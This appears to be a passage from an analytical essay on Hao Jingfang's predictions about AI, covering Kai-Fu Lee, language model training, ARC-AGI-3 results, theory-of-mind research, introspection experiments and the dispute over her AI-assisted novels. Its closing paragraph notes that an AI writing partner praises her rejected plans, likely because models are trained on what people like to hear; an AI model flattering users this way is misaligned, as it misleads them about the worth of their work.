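The book's second essay is about how to prepare. Huang gives its title as *Rengong zhineng shidai women yinggai ruhe xuexi*, or "How to Learn in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". Hao wrote in it that AI could replace people in various data analysis jobs but could not replace people who understand others' inner emotions. She therefore told readers to value the ability to understand other people's thoughts and feelings, which is the skill her question about the cold weather tests.

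In the World Economic Forum article, Hao concentrated on creativity, which she thought schools could teach. She wanted students to practise moving between divergent thinking (producing many possible answers) and convergent thinking (narrowing them down to a good one), and teachers to ask more open questions and let students find problems as well as solve them. She and some friends had started a programme called WePlan to develop such lessons and offer them to children from all families, because she feared that expensive schooling would otherwise widen the gap between rich and poor. She thought online courses and AI could make good teaching cheaper.

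Hao's advice about emotion assumes that machines will remain bad at reading feelings, but her argument from hormones is about having them. A machine without feelings could still compete with a nurse or a counsellor if it judged moods accurately, so language models challenge this part of the essay more than AlphaGo did.

Hao's story "Where Are You" suggests a better reason to expect some of this work to stay human. A company sells an AI double that imitates its owner's personality and speaks for him when he is busy. During a quarrel, the double comforts the inventor's girlfriend before he can, and she thinks it makes him seem insincere. The product also fails with customers. People may want comfort from someone who cares, in which case perfect words from a machine would not be enough. But this protects only the jobs in which customers mind the difference, and someone who wants a refund probably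 does not.

When Hao raised the fear that AI would make most people useless, Liu Cixin replied that no scientific law requires people to work for the right to live, and that society could change its economic arrangements. Hao thought welfare could keep people alive but not give them hope.

### Kai-Fu Lee's parallel argument

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who ran an investment firm and had previously headed Google in China, also used AlphaGo to ask what AI would leave for people. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Lee (2017) contrasted the program with Ke Jie, who cried after losing to it. He wrote that AlphaGo felt no joy, did not want to hug anyone, and had no desire to stay alive when Google shut it down. In *We Are Here To Create*, Lee (2018) added that AI at the time could not learn common sense or work across several fields, much as Hao had argued.

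Lee was gloomier about jobs. He expected machines to replace half of them within fifteen or twenty years, too quickly for societies to adjust as they had during the Industrial Revolution. For example, a program that predicts who will repay a loan would outperform 99% of loan officers and replace them. Like Hao, he doubted that money would be enough. A basic income could replace lost wages, but many people also found their reason for living in hard work.

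Lee was more relaxed about the machines themselves. He reasoned that AI could have no desire to dominate people because it had no self-awareness, and he called the dystopian talk nonsense. His argument holds only if domination requires such a desire. Zeus has no emotions and still runs everyone's life, and Hao had warned at Boao that a networked superintelligence could control people through their devices.

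Lee answered that creating and loving remain for people. "Only what AI cannot do can possibly be a reason for your existence," he wrote. On this view, the purpose of a human life depends on what engineers can build. If a program learned to write good novels, novelists would lose a reason to exist, which seems wrong. People still play Go, though programs play it better, and Lee allowed that someone can find calm and growth in practising calligraphy repeatedly.

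Hao's essays come close to the same mistake when they look for abilities that machines lack, but one of her worries does not depend on what machines can do. In the superintelligence essay, she feared that people would increasingly disregard their own emotions and come to believe that data records could represent everything about a person. Humans would then resemble AI. This happens in "Humanity's Island", where citizens have brain chips that improve their intellect and suppress their emotions. It could also happen without chips. If a hospital judged its nurses only by how many patients they saw in an hour, they would soon have little reason to ask why a patient was complaining about the cold.

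## Language models and Hao's own use of AI, 2018–2026

The language models that followed Hao's lecture have more in common with AlphaGo than one might expect. AlphaGo's first network learned to predict an expert's next move, and a language model learns from books, websites and other writing to predict the next word (strictly the next token, which can be part of a word). Training adjusts the network's numbers θ to make this sum small:

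−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ)

Here p is the probability the model gave to wₜ, the word that actually came next, given the words before it. A confident right guess adds almost nothing to the sum, and a confident wrong one adds a lot. To write, the model picks a probable word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Most of these models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in June 2017. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the current one, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "loan". Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. The biggest difference is that AlphaGo's examples were all Go positions, while language models learn from people's writing about nearly everything.

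### What a model can learn from text

Language models that anyone can use on a phone now answer the Columbus question with a sensible list of dishes and reasons. The models may have learned the answer from accounts of Hao's lecture, which have been online for years, but current ones also handle variations, such as a world with peanuts but no chilli.

Benchmarks also show this breadth. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of factual knowledge and on another that combines knowledge with reasoning. It ranks Astra first on tests of scientific research work, building interactive 3D scenes and planning for robots. These rankings only compare models with each other, so they don't show how a person would do. But one network competes in all of these fields, whereas AlphaGo only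 played Go.

Yuan also repeats Geoffrey Hinton's example of a language model connecting different fields. Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, asked GPT-4 what a compost heap has in common with an atomic bomb. It answered that a hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Both are chain reactions, on very different scales. Hinton argues that a network has to fit a huge amount of text into a limited set of numbers, and that storing a shared pattern once takes less room than storing every case separately. If so, training rewards finding links between fields such as gardening and nuclear physics.

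Yuan also tried to show that text contains the raw material for common sense. Yuan picked 33 of the first 500 sentences containing "table" in a Peking University corpus. Together they describe what tables are made of, what shapes they come in, what people do at them, and what happens when someone's head hits one. They also help with a Chinese phrase that literally means "sit on a table" but often means sitting at one. Sentences about hunger likewise mention rumbling stomachs, shaking muscles and having no money for food. Yuan compares a model that learns from such sentences to a person blind from birth who knows that grass is green.

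The main evidence against this view in Yuan's article is a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 predicted how actions such as boiling water would change a simulated world described in words. It was right only about 60% of the time. Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, took this as support for his view that language models have no proper model of the world. Others replied that 60% accuracy without special training already amounts to a partial model. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models have been tested on a much harder version of the same problem.

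### Abstraction in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan, which calls for abstraction. People can solve all the games. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one.

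The two setups differ mainly in memory, as ARC Prize explained in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The earlier GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize made this change, so the model probably lost most of the missing points because of poor note-taking rather than an inability to find the rules. As for whether this help is fair, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that general settings available to every customer are allowed, but software built for the benchmark is not.

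The test setup also makes it harder to judge how sudden the progress was. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but OpenAI said GPT-5.6 could beat a rival's 30.16% with a newer interface and two extra settings. Even so, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which supplies all the clues. The model evidently found it easier to find a rule in examples it was given than to decide what to try next.

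Critics such as Marcus and Zhu had complained that deep learning needed too much experience. ARC Prize measured this by counting actions, and had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. It tested about 500 members of the public, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than their median on 96% of levels. Its training had given it an enormous head start, and the argument over Zhu's crow was about how to count such a head start.

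As it played, Astra wrote itself a compact code for the positions of objects and the order of moves. With programming tools, it built working models of some games and checked its predictions against what happened, the skill GPT-4 had lacked in the boiling-water experiment. A trained network came up with useful symbols by itself, so engineers did not have to add the symbol manipulation that Marcus had wanted.

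ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, so an action has the same effect every time, unlike a remark about the weather.

### Reading other people

Psychologists often test a child's theory of mind with a story about a false belief. Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. The child then has to say where Anna will look. The right answer is the drawer, even though the child knows the keys are on the shelf.

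Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, reviewed 26 studies that tested language models on theory-of-mind tasks involving beliefs, intentions, emotions and indirect speech. GPT-4 passed a high proportion of the tasks, and the reviewers judged current models' performance similar to that of humans. They also concluded that the underlying process is fundamentally different, since a child develops the ability with a brain and a social life.

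GPT-4 sometimes relied on superficial patterns in a story, lost track of the order of events, or replaced a question about what one person thinks another believes with a simpler one. It could also be too cautious to guess what a character believed. One remedy was to have the model first cut the story down to what the character knows, then answer. In the broken boiler story, that means removing the breakdown before asking what the boss thinks. People seem to do this unprompted, but the fact that a prompt can help suggests that GPT-4 often had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it.

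The review mostly covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the failures it lists are not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026. The successes it reports already count against the claim that machines cannot read people, but not against the claim that they cannot feel anything.

### Self-reports and felt experience

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether the company's model Claude could notice changes in its own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern that a concept such as "text in capital letters" produced in the network, added that pattern to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It sometimes did so immediately, before the concept had affected any output from which Claude could have inferred it.

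AlphaGo could not do this. Claude's report was also more than a label with the program's name on it, because it depended on something happening inside Claude. But the report was unreliable, and a system can detect its own internal state without experiencing it, as a car does when it detects a fault in its engine.

That August, Anthropic also let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end some conversations in its chat app, as a last resort when a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests. In earlier tests, Claude had tended to leave such conversations when it could. Anthropic was highly uncertain whether Claude had any welfare to protect, but thought the precaution was easy to take. Claude's behaviour is the closest example so far to Hao's imaginary AlphaGo that would rather see a film. It suggests a fairly stable preference, which could guide what Claude does whether or not Claude feels anything. But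 Anthropic's training shaped that preference, and its staff decided when Claude could act on it.

Lin Zuoquan, an AI researcher at Peking University, explains the gap between behaviour and experience in *人工意识* ("Artificial Consciousness", 2025). Philosophers imagine a "zombie" that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If such a zombie is possible, no list of behaviours can prove that experience is present. A theory of consciousness might help, but there are more than twenty, and a large experiment published in 2025 did not fully confirm either of the two leading theories it tested. Public impressions are not much help either, since 67% of people in a survey Lin cites attributed consciousness to ChatGPT.

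Lin concludes that today's AI is not conscious and will not be within ten years, but his own argument does not justify that much confidence. If nobody knows what would be sufficient for consciousness, nobody can be sure that a machine lacks it. Even after the experiments with Claude, the evidence for Hao's claim about feelings is little different from what it was in 2017.

### Computing power or a new method

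Her claim about computing power is easier to test, but people disagree about what would count as refuting it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay in September 2026 that appears to refute it. According to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news summary, he attributed AI's progress mainly to a crude rule, that more computing power produces more intelligence. Many people had expected that a breakthrough in algorithms or cognitive science would have to come first. OpenAI's researchers had noticed the trend by around 2017 and bet on it.

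*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) also credits a method. Pachocki recalls a project in mid-2023 that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Yuan gives two examples of how much reasoning can improve results. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o. In poker, 20 seconds of thought per hand improved one program as much as making it 100,000 times larger. Thinking for longer also uses computing power, but the model could not have learned how to use the time just from having more chips.

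A defender of Hao could go further and say that the transformer and training on text were exactly the new methods her lecture called for. There is some evidence for this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. With about 10¹⁵ calculations of training, an LSTM needed roughly 6 times as much computing power to do as well as a transformer. With 10¹⁷, it needed 28 times as much. Those two figures fit a simple formula, where C is the number of calculations:

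advantage ≈ 6 × (C / 10¹⁵)^(1/3)

By this formula, every thousandfold increase in computing power makes the transformer's advantage ten times larger. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that the advantage was about 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 transformer. A company that had only bought more chips for its LSTMs would have fallen further and further behind. But the transformer would have looked like a modest improvement in a small experiment, so researchers had to scale it up to see how good it was.

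The role of training data complicates both accounts. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data, but warns that the estimates are very uncertain.

I think the defence works for little more than the words "by itself", since computing power did need new methods and new data. But the transformer had already existed for five months when Hao spoke, and it is still a deep network that finds patterns in examples. Anyone who took her to mean that AI would have to abandon deep learning would have backed the wrong research.

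### The dispute over 银河学院

By then Hao was running a children's education business, which made audio courses and later a game-like learning app. In 2025 she began publishing 银河学院 ("Galaxy Academy"), a science fiction series about a primary school pupil called Ling Xiaobu. In an interview published in early June 2026, she said AI's share of the writing had reached half. Guangming Online's *知名作家承认用AI写作* (2026) quotes her as adding that her editors kept praising her 2026 work and that readers could not tell which parts AI had written. At Boao, Wang Xiaochuan had doubted that AI would write that well within thirty years.

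By 15 June the remark was trending on the social network Weibo. In IT之家's *科幻作家郝景芳承认新书的AI写作比重占到一半* (2026), one reader complained that a writer had given up her own pen, while another called the admission a big step forward. Other critics accused Hao of betraying originality and using up readers' trust, and some felt cheated.

Hao first clarified that AI had played 50% of the role, for example by designing props and filling in the fictional world, but had not written 50% of the text. She later said that AI had helped with some of about 30 steps but that she had written every line (潮新闻, *雨果奖得主郝景芳回应质疑*, 2026). She put together her own AI assistant, which has a local store of information about her plots, characters and style. She also checked the setting of the series with a physics professor at Stanford.

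Her account in October is harder to reconcile with "every line". In 羊城晚报's *专访郝景芳* (2026), she gave the example of Darwin's voyage, where AI looks up what the crew ate and wore and writes a first draft. After fact-checking and selection, she puts the literary parts together herself. She also said that she types all the dialogue, so she probably doesn't type everything else. Only her drafts could show whether she rewrites everything AI writes, but her June remark about readers suggests that some of its wording survived.

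With AI, a volume of 50,000 to 60,000 Chinese characters takes Hao about three weeks, down from more than two months.

Hao thinks critics apply a double standard. If a person reads a thousand books and writes a new one, we call it original, and she sees no reason to judge a machine differently when it does the same after reading ten thousand. She would judge both by how closely the result resembles existing work. She would like readers to compare books without knowing which ones involved AI.

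Such a test would measure quality, but many of the complaints were about trust. A reader who enjoyed 银河学院 can still object, much as the girlfriend in Hao's story "Where Are You" minds being comforted by an AI double. Hao says she has no problem with labelling AI work, though she doubts labels change what people watch or read.

In *郝景芳用AI写书没问题* (2026), Zhao Wenyuan defends Hao's use of AI but worries about fairness. Hao hopes AI will let people with good stories but little skill at telling them become writers. Zhao points out that richer writers can buy better models, and that a famous author gets better shelf space and endorsements for a book of the same quality. He also wants authors who take credit for AI's work to accept full responsibility for it.

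### What Hao now leaves to people

Hao still finds AI bad at writing veiled negotiation. Negotiators hide their positions and test each other's intentions, but the AI has them make open threats and offers. It has the same trouble with quarrels, where two people may both want to make up and still say things that hurt. The AI has each of them directly pursue what they want.

This is close to her 2017 question about the cold, except that the machine now has to write a hint rather than understand one. A model could do well on the tasks that Du and colleagues reviewed and still produce clumsy dialogue, just as many people who notice every undertone in a novel could not write it. Hao's evidence is one novelist's experience with her own system, so better instructions or another model might give better results.

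She also leaves judgement to people. AI may suggest ten objects that could help a hero escape, but the writer has to recognise the good one. Hao compares AI to a food market that also chops the vegetables and does some of the frying, while the cook decides on the dish. But machines can also choose among options. AlphaGo mainly chose among possible moves, and Astra had to select which of its notes to keep. Choosing is harder in fiction because no final score shows whether the choice was right.

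Zhao also quotes Hao's claim that AI can reach 90 points in every field but cannot replace people who reach 99. This gap is much smaller than the one Hao described in 2017, when she named abilities that machines lacked. A better model could close it, as Go programs did long ago.

Hao says she isn't worried about being replaced, because writing depends on a strong intention and her own will remains at its centre. This recalls the student choosing between English and programming, but the argument no longer depends on machines being unable to choose. Hao wants to write a realistic novel about the founders, investors and parents she has met in ten years of business, and she could still want to write it even if an AI one day wrote a better book about them.

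Her attitude to AI as company has changed more. Her earlier collection 孤独深处 ("In the Depths of Solitude") reflects a time when she had nobody to discuss her ideas with. Now she describes AI as a partner that really listens. When she rejects its plan, its reply may be that her idea has made the story better, and she finds it heart-warming to watch it work. The comfort she gets from it is real, but developers train models partly on what people like to hear, so the praise is weak evidence that anything in the model cares about her story.
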